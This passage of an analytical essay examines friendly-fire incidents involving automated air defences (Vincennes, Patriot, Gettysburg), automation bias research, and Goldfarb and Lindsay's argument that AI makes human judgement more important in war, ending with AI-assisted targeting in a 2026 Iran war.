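The F-14 label probably came from a quirk in an identification device. An operator had selected the airliner with it as the plane left Bandar Abbas, but the device stayed pointed at the area around the airport until someone moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the runway could have answered instead, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The signal appeared only briefly, and Aegis never attached it to the airliner's track. But somebody announced an F-14 over the ship's internal circuits, and most of the control room accepted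 it.

A petty officer on the Vincennes kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, shouting towards the end, while his display showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects. Several men later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

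The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. For most of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the consoles. An officer stood up and told him the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 away, then turned the firing key himself. The ship's only working Phalanx was in automatic mode with hold fire on, and played no part.

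The Vincennes is a poor example of a machine out of human control. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats testified that the figures didn't "mean anything, because I reacted to people", namely shipmates he trusted. General George Crist, the regional commander, noted that a glance at that officer's screen would have exposed the error. The crew of the nearby frigate USS Sides had much the same information, and her captain judged the aircraft harmless, though he wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't flying towards him.

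Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that even without the F-14 report Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield that was closing fast and ignoring warnings. On that view, the short time and the surrounding battle led to the shootdown, and a better display might not have prevented it. Crist, by contrast, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. The large screens in the control room couldn't show altitude, and both Crowe and Fogarty wanted the Navy to look into that.

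The official account should be treated with some caution because the US armed forces were investigating themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe's first public statement wrongly said the airliner was diving and outside its corridor, and overstated its speed. In 1992 he acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. These facts matter a great deal to the question of blame, but much less to the question of altitude, because the tapes and the witnesses on the Sides agree about it.

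### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew checked for an identification signal, got none and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

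The inquiry behind the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found a long list of contributing causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile drew on models from all over the world, so it was broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence on that classification. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means cut off from headquarters and has nothing to do with the computer firing on its own.)

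The crew had about a minute. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training used generic threats and included little practice in spotting false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, automation played a larger part than in the Tornado case. Officers who believed a missile was coming ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising that the battery was in automatic mode, and the system fired once the launchers were ready.

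The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure in the war was "largely automatic" and poorly suited to the conditions. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also remained "puzzled" that the Pentagon had never properly fixed the main identification system, which had already performed badly in training exercises.

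A system can be accurate and still be dangerous. The Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, a rate that most people would probably call excellent. But there were only nine real missiles, so the batteries shot down two friendly aircraft for nine enemy weapons. If Iraq had fired 900, with the same number of friendly flights and the same error rate, the two losses would have seemed minor compared with the protection. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a design like the Patriot's, but it was dangerous to use that design in a sky full of friendly aircraft, as the Army did.

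### Automation bias

The Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado resembles behaviour psychologists have observed in the laboratory. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task that included watching gauges, which were always correct. Half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. On events that the aid failed to flag, students with the aid responded about 59% of the time, against 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases.

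Students in a laboratory have far less at stake than a missile crew, but Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found similar errors in 1998 among airline pilots in a simulator. Those pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared, much as the men on the Vincennes misremembered the aircraft's altitude.

Reliance on automated advice varies with experience. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short course could make an operator more likely to over-rely on the system. The participants were members of the public, though, so the study can't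 show where a trained Patriot crew would fall in this pattern.

Automation bias does not fit the Vincennes well, because the crew believed each other over the computer. The original F-14 report did come from a machine, but the crew seized on that one reading because it matched their fears and disregarded the many that didn't. Requiring operators to trust the computer more would have helped in 1988 but done harm in 2003. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot shootdowns for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that giving operators more control does little good unless they are trained to use it. Operators who mostly watch a screen get little practice at judging the rare cases when it is wrong.

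### Mistakes since 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, in an incident that seems much like that of the Vincennes. Both men in the lost jet ejected and survived. The ship's crew had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation. Hours earlier, Yemen's Houthi movement had fired drones and cruise missiles at the carrier group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his team couldn't help him recover it. In a summary reposted by SeaWaves, the Navy blamed too little joint training and a lack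 of "forceful backup", meaning sailors speaking up when they think a superior is wrong.

On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured more than 30 people. Officials first blamed an Iranian drone. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that most of the damage came from a Patriot interceptor fired by a US battery. Bahrain then acknowledged that a Patriot was involved but told Reuters that the missile had hit a drone and saved lives, according to Mint's *US-operated Patriot missile likely involved in Bahrain blast on March 9*. Video and satellite images can't show whether a person or the computer chose to fire.

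Pilots, not automated systems, appear to have caused the other friendly-fire losses in that war. On 2 March three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait. Early reports blamed ground-based air defences, but Ryan later reported, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, that a Kuwaiti fighter responding to aerial activity was suspected. On 4 December another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to a preliminary military finding reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. All the aircrew survived. Pilots make these mistakes too, so a friendly-fire incident counts against automatic weapons only if people in the same position would have done better.

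### Did any of these mistakes widen a war?

None of them did, as far as the public record goes. Iran did not openly retaliate for Flight 655. It accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq fifteen days later. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision because Iran's leaders believed it was deliberate, which helped persuade them that the United States was about to enter the war in earnest. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

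This is less reassuring than it looks. In most of these cases the victim was an ally or the shooter's own side, and allies share radio channels, commanders and a strong wish to believe that a shooting was an accident. Britain was never going to attack the United States over the loss of a Tornado. Flight 655 is the clearest test involving an adversary, but Iran was by then exhausted by eight years of war. A rising power in a tense crisis might respond differently.

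None of these cases involved automatic weapons on both sides, which a flash war requires. Two incidents came a little closer, because one system's reaction set off another's. In February 1991 a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had released against an Iraqi missile, and a few rounds struck the Missouri. In 2003 a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the pilot attacked the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Both exchanges were between forces on the same side and ended after a single step.

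### From defensive guns to drone swarms

Defensive systems react to incoming objects. If two hostile navies both leave their Phalanx guns on automatic a hundred kilometres apart, neither gun can set off the other, whereas two attacking swarms can because each reacts partly to the other's movements. The safe record of defensive weapons is therefore weak evidence about the risk of the runaway exchanges that Altmann and Sauer fear.

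Target recognition is also easier for the defender. A sea-skimming missile is fast, low and headed for the ship, and few harmless objects share all three features. The Patriot's errors occurred when its criteria for identifying missiles were broad enough to include aircraft. A swarm hunting vehicles or launchers would have to distinguish them from trucks and buses, often while the enemy was trying to deceive it. A Phalanx crew is aboard the same ship as the gun and can switch it off, but a swarm's operators may be far away with no working radio link.

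Swarms patrolling during a crisis would also encounter a smaller proportion of real threats. The Patriots in 2003 faced an enemy that was firing missiles, but almost all the aircraft and ships the swarms met would have crews that did not intend to attack.

The comparison favours swarms in one respect, because shooting down an unmanned drone kills nobody, which makes it easier for a government not to retaliate. When Iran destroyed a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

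## The economic argument that AI makes human judgement more important in war

Will Rogers, the captain of the *Vincennes*, had less than four minutes to identify the approaching aircraft and decide how much danger to his ship he would accept to avoid killing airline passengers. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the first task was prediction and the second was judgement. They argue that AI makes prediction easier, which makes judgement more valuable, so an armed force that uses a lot of AI will depend on its people more than ever.

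### The four parts of a decision

Goldfarb developed the underlying economics with Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans to explain how machine learning affects ordinary businesses. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which roughly match the four steps of the OODA loop.

In this argument, prediction means filling in any missing information, so software that labels a blurred shape in a photograph as a tank is predicting, just as weather-forecasting software is. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives the example of an umbrella. A weather program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take the umbrella depends on how much its owner minds getting wet compared with carrying it.

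Suppose an air force is considering bombing a bridge behind the enemy's front. The data are satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted radio messages and an engineer's drawings. The predictions include which unit is hiding in the trees nearby, whether it will cross tonight, whether two bombs will bring down the span, how long repairs will take and who else will be on the road. The judgement is how much each outcome matters. Delaying an enemy brigade for two days might save a town, but the air force's own army may want the bridge next month, and local people need it to reach a hospital. Somebody has to weigh these against each other, however many satellite pictures the air force has. The action is the flight and the release of the bombs. New pictures then show whether the span fell.

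When a good gets cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, so cheaper bread raises demand for butter. People use data and judgement with prediction, so cheaper prediction raises demand for both. Once forecasts are cheap, an air force can have one for every bridge in a country, and each forecast brings a decision that nobody had to make before.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect and a limit to it. The enemy has 100 bridges and will use 30 of them in an attack tomorrow. Destroying a bridge that the enemy is about to use is worth 10 points. Destroying any bridge also has a downside, and officers have to judge how many points to subtract for it. Without a forecast, each bridge has a 30% chance of being used, so bombing it gains 3 points on average before that subtraction. A fair forecast sorts the bridges into 20 with a 90% chance of use, 20 with a 45% chance and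 60 with a 5% chance. A perfect forecast identifies the 30 that the enemy will use. The table gives the number of bridges worth bombing.

| Cost of destroying a bridge | No forecast | Fair forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 points | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 points | 0 | 20 | 30 |

Suppose one officer puts the cost at 4 points and another puts it at 6. Without a forecast they agree, because both would leave every bridge standing. With a fair forecast they disagree about 20 bridges, and if 6 is the right figure, the officer who uses 4 wastes 30 points. With a perfect forecast they agree again.

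So careful judgement helps most when forecasts are good but still uncertain, which is probably normal for military intelligence. As forecasts approach certainty, a crude instruction that a general could write before the war, such as "bomb any bridge the enemy is about to use", works nearly as well as carefully weighing the consequences.

### Where war is short of data and clear goals

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the value of AI to depend on how much good data a task offers and how easily people can say what they want from it.

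| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

Fuel supply is a good candidate for full automation, because an army has years of records on how much fuel its lorries use and nobody disputes that the lorries should have enough. Strategy is poorly suited to it, because each war has few close precedents and the members of a government often want different things from it.

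Targeting errors arise when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because the machine acts on bad information as if it were reliable. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fits this description, since nobody disputed that it should shoot down missiles but its software defined them too loosely. Intelligence work has the opposite problem, with plentiful data but goals that can change. Drones and satellites produce more video than analysts can watch, so software that sifts it is very useful, but people still have to notice when the mission has changed and earlier patterns no longer matter.

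Most fighting falls in the part of the table where data is scarce and goals are controversial. Data is scarce because an enemy hides, lies and jams radios, and killing people for political ends is highly controversial. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect full automation to be common in offices and depots but rare in combat.

They sorted tasks by argument and example, without measuring how AI performs in each cell. A task can also move between cells as AI changes. In 2020 an image classifier needed thousands of labelled pictures of a vehicle. A current model has general knowledge from its training and can often give sensible results from a handful of pictures or a written description, so data that used to count as sparse may now be enough.

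### The institutions that automation needs

Lindsay (2023) argues that AI has done so well in business because peaceful economies supply the conditions for it. Companies share technical standards, keep records in similar formats and can rely on contracts and courts. A ride-hailing firm can automate routes and billing because the streets are on standard maps, it has records of earlier trips and it knows roughly what its customers want. In war, no court enforces agreements, and the other side has a strong incentive to corrupt the records.

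He checks this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017 as signs that a task suits machine learning:

- clear inputs and outputs
- large sets of examples
- clear goals and feedback
- no long chains of reasoning that need common sense
- no need to explain the decision in detail
- some tolerance for error
- a situation that doesn't change quickly
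- no need for physical skill.

Lindsay finds that war fits almost none of these criteria well. The exception is tolerance for error, since commanders routinely accept that some bombs will miss.

Some of this argument is out of date. Language models now handle long chains of reasoning and can explain their decisions at length, though the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. The condition about change holds up much better. If AI speeds up the fighting, tactics will change faster too, and software trained on last month's battles will go out of date sooner. The effect is strongest for small systems such as drone software, which depend most on examples of the exact task.

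Lindsay also revives an argument from the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. He argued that nobody could write reliable software to counter warheads and decoys whose characteristics would stay unknown until battle, or test it realistically beforehand. Ordinary military software becomes reliable because people repair it in use. Programmers flew out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

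Parnas's point counts most against the very short war that the alarming argument describes, because in a war that lasts an afternoon the software has to work the first time. In a long war engineers can keep correcting it, which improves the machines but takes continued human work.

Lindsay expects automation to succeed where something such as geography, doctrine or routine limits surprises. This fits the record of the Phalanx gun, which works over open water against an easily recognised target. He also expects AI to suit police states, which have strong institutions, plenty of data on their citizens and settled goals.

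### Larger staffs and new targets

Goldfarb and Lindsay support their forecast with history. Industrial armies made up for inaccurate weapons with volume, using musket volleys and later the bombing of whole areas, which required very large forces. Digital sensors and guided weapons let smaller forces hit targets more precisely, but someone had to choose those targets, so headquarters grew and their staff needed more education. AI is now taking over some of the work of interpreting information. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to shift again, this time to choosing what to predict, checking the data and deciding how to act on the predictions.

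People found new work after earlier rounds of automation, but that doesn't guarantee they will after this one. Once machines do the orienting, deciding will be the only step of the cycle left to people. Whether the pattern continues therefore depends almost entirely on whether machines can decide, and there is no historical evidence on that.

Goldfarb and Lindsay think better prediction can centralize or decentralize authority. If officers can say in advance exactly what to do in each case, a few people at the top can give the orders and machines can carry them out. If the right choice depends on the details of the situation, more people have to decide on the spot. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, but treating diabetes or depression requires a doctor who knows the patient.

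They think war is mostly of the second sort, like diabetes. General Charles Krulak of the US Marines coined the phrase "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose choice on a street corner can have political consequences. They expect a strategic corporal using AI to judge whether the data behind a forecast are sound and to repair the software when something new comes up. They also expect more politicians, lawyers and allies to have a say in how the forecasts guide the fighting. Each of them can delay a decision or bargain over it, so headquarters could take longer to decide even if the software speeds up the analysis.

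The enemy will also adapt to the software. He can use tactics it wasn't trained on or feed it false data. He can also target human judgement directly, for example by parking a missile launcher beside a school. The software may find the launcher as easily as before, but deciding whether to hit it is much harder, and a strike that kills children may split an alliance. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars like this to drag on with ambiguous results.

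Lindsay adds a reason specific to robots. War is partly a test of which side is willing to suffer more, and a state that sends machines reveals little about its willingness. Its enemy may test that willingness in other ways, by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots or prolonging it. Lindsay cites Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh's study of US drone strikes in Pakistan, which found signs that militants under drone attack turned more to civilian targets.

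The claim that harder decisions lead to longer wars is weaker than the rest of the argument, because these countermeasures take time. In a conventional fight, a force that loses most of its aircraft and radars on the first morning may never get to poison the enemy's data, though its country could still resist by other means. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that AI could make war faster and more volatile, and they treat long, indecisive war as a possibility that others have neglected.

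### What the argument implies for deterrence

Lindsay has since become more cautious about the overall effect. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, works through the standard bargaining model of war, in which two states dispute something and either can fight for it. Suppose the prize is worth 100, state A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A expects 50 from a war and B expects 30, so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

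If robots cut the cost of war to 2 for each side, the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 58 and 62, and negotiators can miss it more easily. A secret advantage is worse because it can leave no deal that both sides would accept. If the cost is still 10 but a hidden AI system has raised A's chance of winning to 85%, A wants at least 75, while B, unaware of the system, will offer at most 70. A could reveal the system, but B would then prepare for it, and many uses of AI depend on surprise. Lindsay concludes that if AI adds power without reducing uncertainty, miscalculation and failures of deterrence become more likely.

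AI can also make war less likely, since an advantage that both sides know about may persuade the weaker one to make concessions, and weapons that can do more damage make war less attractive. Lindsay calls the total effect indeterminate. He is sceptical of quick robot wars, but one can share his scepticism and still expect AI to weaken deterrence, because A's leaders would hold out for 75 even if they were wrong about the 85%.

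### Judging in advance, and tolerating mistakes

An Aegis crew can put all of its judgement about risk into the ship's rules before any missile appears, and the ship can then fight at machine speed. So even if human judgement is as important as Goldfarb and Lindsay say, people may exercise it days or months before the shooting. Their argument is a good objection to the idea that machines will make people unimportant, but it works against machine-speed combat only if rules written in advance fail quickly.

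There is reason to think that the rules will often fail, because the enemy looks for cases they don't cover. In the Tornado shootdown, the rule failed even without an enemy trying to exploit it. It is unclear how long a set of rules lasts before someone has to rewrite it. If rules last for weeks, machines can do a great deal of fighting between rewrites, but if they last an hour, officers will be constantly rewriting them.

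The economic theory behind the argument is also more conditional than the comparison with bread and butter suggests. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb showed that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult. They also found that in complicated environments, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends a great deal on whether better prediction allows decisions to be automated. Judgement is hardest in war. A government that can't decide what it wants from a war may get little from better forecasts, so AI might not make judgement more valuable in strategy and command, where that effect matters most to the military version of the argument.

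A rival may also decide to accept mistakes. Imagine a careful force that makes four strikes an hour, 95% of them on real targets, and a reckless one that makes ten an hour at 80%. The reckless force makes 8 hits and 2 mistakes, against 3.8 hits and 0.2 mistakes for the careful one. It does better unless the harm from each mistake outweighs the benefit of about 2.3 hits. Wasting a drone does much less harm than that, while shooting down an ally's aircraft might do a lot more.

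Decoys can reverse the result. If they cut the reckless force's accuracy to 40% and the careful force sees through them, the reckless force makes 4 hits and 6 mistakes, while the careful force makes 3.8 hits. The reckless force is then ahead only if a mistake counts for less than about a thirtieth of a hit. So Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that careful forces will do better depends on enemies who are good at deception, or on governments that care whom they kill by mistake. Lindsay rightly notes that how much error to accept is itself a matter of judgement, but a ruthless government can make that judgement once, at the start, and leave the rest to the machines.

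### AI that forecasts and plans

In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay could describe recent progress in AI as progress in prediction, not in automating the human mind. In 2023, Lindsay still called artificial general intelligence science fiction. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and the improvement has different implications for prediction and judgement.

AI programs have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters at predicting public events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI programs on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck, whereas they had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI programs also came first, second and fifth in the site's open contest in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now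 beats some of the best human forecasters*. But four of the professionals still beat every individual program, and a team of all 274 programs did far worse than a team of the best ten, so choosing which forecasts to trust still matters a lot.

The result is less certain when the human forecasts are old. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a tie with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that the human forecasts in that comparison dated from July 2024. Good Judgment's business is human superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. Wilson's contest is better evidence because people and programs faced the same questions in the same season.

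This evidence mostly confirms the first step of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, that prediction is getting cheap. It is weaker evidence about prediction in war. A typical question in the spring round, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Tesla wasn't trying to deceive the forecasters, but an enemy brigade planning to cross a bridge will try to hide that.

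Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting firm, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that subjective judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to think, because a program can look up the record where a person has to rely on a feel for how things go. Goldfarb and Lindsay would class that feel as prediction, so the skill he describes machines taking over is not one they reserved for people. De Neufville also suspects that the real difficulty is working out how to use the forecasts, which is very close to what Goldfarb and Lindsay expected.

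Tests on ordinary office work come closer to measuring judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, although two led its index of AI capabilities. The tasks require models to gather context, use tools and handle the kind of complexity that Epoch's staff deal with. Models could fall short on any of these, so the grades are compatible with Goldfarb and Lindsay's view but don't show that the models fell short for lack of judgement.

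OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) only partly fits the two-by-two table. The company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, where there is plenty of data and it is clear what has gone wrong. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run its models for users. That work also has a fairly clear goal, so something besides data and judgement must be limiting the agents, perhaps the difficulty of the engineering. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

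AI can also plan. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic reported that one engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced one that works. The engineer supplied the goal, but building an operating system involves many tradeoffs, and the model settled most of them without asking. This is hard to reconcile with Goldfarb and Lindsay's statement that each prediction needs a human to decide what the outcomes are worth. A person seems to be necessary for the large choices, and for the small ones only if their combined result is something that person would have refused.

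Accounts differ on how well AI models recognise which choices matter most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in routine gaps in its instructions but waits for a person before consequential decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that its successor solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He is one reviewer, and OpenAI was describing its own product. A drone commander would want to know which description fits a model before telling it to hold a river crossing with "reasonable" force.

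A deeper problem with drawing the line at judgement is that a model can try to predict judgement too. Goldfarb and Lindsay define prediction as filling in missing information, and what a commander would decide is missing information. A model can try to infer it from his orders, his past choices and what people have written about war and ethics. If the model gets good at this, the commander's judgement still sets the standard, but he no longer has to be there. The limit at present is probably the scarcity of examples, because few commanders have made many decisions of the kind that matters most, and an enemy will try to create situations in which even the commander doesn't know what he wants.

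### What would refute the argument

The fast targeting in Iran and the ground robots in Ukraine count against Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument only if people also did less of the deciding and the army didn't need as many extra people to support the machines. Better target recognition wouldn't refute the argument, because Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to get better at prediction. A quick victory over a much weaker enemy wouldn't refute it either, because that enemy would probably have lost anyway.

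The argument would be wrong if an armed force let software choose what to attack and what to spare, fought for months against a capable enemy who was trying to fool it, and did at least as well as a similar force that left those choices to officers. The software would have to cope with situations its rules hadn't covered, and the force would have to manage without a growing staff to rewrite the rules, clean the data and repair the systems. If the staff grew, or if results worsened each time the enemy changed tactics until officers stepped in, Goldfarb and Lindsay would be right on the main point.

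An exercise could test sooner and more cheaply whether machines can supply judgement. Umpires would give the same written orders to an AI system and a group of staff officers, confront both with events that nobody had planned for, and ask the commander to rate the decisions without knowing who had made them. If the commander rated the system's decisions as highly as the officers', the claim that machines can't supply judgement would be seriously weakened. Setting the test in advance matters because otherwise a defender of the argument can call whatever people still do "judgement", even if they only switch the machine on. Good ratings for the system wouldn't refute the separate moral claim that a person ought to answer for killing.

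## The 2026 war on Iran: fast targeting and a long war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American officers chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes what to strike. The war is still going on nine months later, so it is a useful test of whether finding and hitting targets quickly is enough to win.

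### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, one analyst in 2022 would have needed 85 years to look through the satellite pictures that one American company, Maxar, took in a single day.

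Suppose a drone films a missile launcher half hidden under trees. Going by CSIS's account and Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, the software and its users deal with it roughly like this:

1. Maven puts the video on a single map along with satellite pictures, radar signals and other intelligence. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources by 2024.
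2. An image-recognition model draws a yellow box around the launcher and attaches a confidence score. An analyst accepts or rejects the label.
3. The launcher joins a list of targets that officers can sort by type and importance.
4. The software proposes aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. An officer orders the strike or passes the proposal to someone more senior.
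6. New video shows the result. The software can then review the damage reports and draw up another list within minutes, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to do this work on eight or nine separate systems and move information between them by hand. Maven keeps a person in the loop, as the Pentagon's directive uses the term. It does most of the observing and much of the orienting, and its suggestions also inform the decisions.

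In late 2024 Palantir added a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. According to CSIS, the two main gains are that officers can question the system in ordinary language and that the model can find patterns over time in thousands of the image-recognition model's detections. One anonymous official, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

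Accounts of what Claude did in Iran differ. The Jerusalem Post, relying on the Wall Street Journal, reported that it suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. Lindsay, in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), said that it helps planners sort information and set priorities, and he classed it as decision support, not a weapon. Both could be describing the same thing, because if a planner asked for every radar station in a province and got a list with coordinates, a reporter could fairly call that suggesting targets.

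Israel had earlier used similar software in Gaza. Its Gospel system proposes buildings to strike, and its Lavender system rates individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Lindsay puts both in the same class as Claude because people make the final decision. But Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced. The Israeli military disputed this account.

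### How much time and staff it saved

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but gives no figure for the earlier period. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites.

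Officials have also described savings on particular tasks. The first three rows below come from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, and from The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The last row comes from CSIS.

| Task | Before | With AI | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
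| Preparing a list of proposed targets | Hours | Several minutes | People involved in a Pentagon inquiry |
| Processing intelligence | Hours or days | Seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command |
| Sending a threat warning to a cockpit | 20 to 30 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds | Lieutenant General Michael Conley, Air Force Special Operations |
| Running a targeting cell | More than 2,000 people | About 20 people | An assessment of Army exercises in 2023–24 |

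The last row is the best evidence so far that machines can replace military staff, but it compares an exercise with a real war. The 2,000 people served the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where they had to deal with real weather, real allies and an enemy who moved. Maven also needs people to keep it running, including Palantir staff who work inside Central Command's headquarters, several of them former senior officers. Nobody has published a count of how many people it took to choose the targets in Iran, which would settle the question.

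Each of the other rows describes one step. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so it takes more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, however quickly an officer picked the target. The warnings to aircrews are different because the message was the slow step, and a pilot who hears about a missile battery in three seconds can still turn away.

The opening pace did not last. If the first day accounts for 1,000 of the 13,000 targets, the other 37 days averaged about 320 a day. I would expect this drop in any air campaign, because planners build the opening target list before the war and attack it with full stocks of missiles, but have to find most later targets during the war. So the first-day figure reflects preparation and the size of the American arsenal at least as much as the speed of the software.

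### Two verdicts on the outcome

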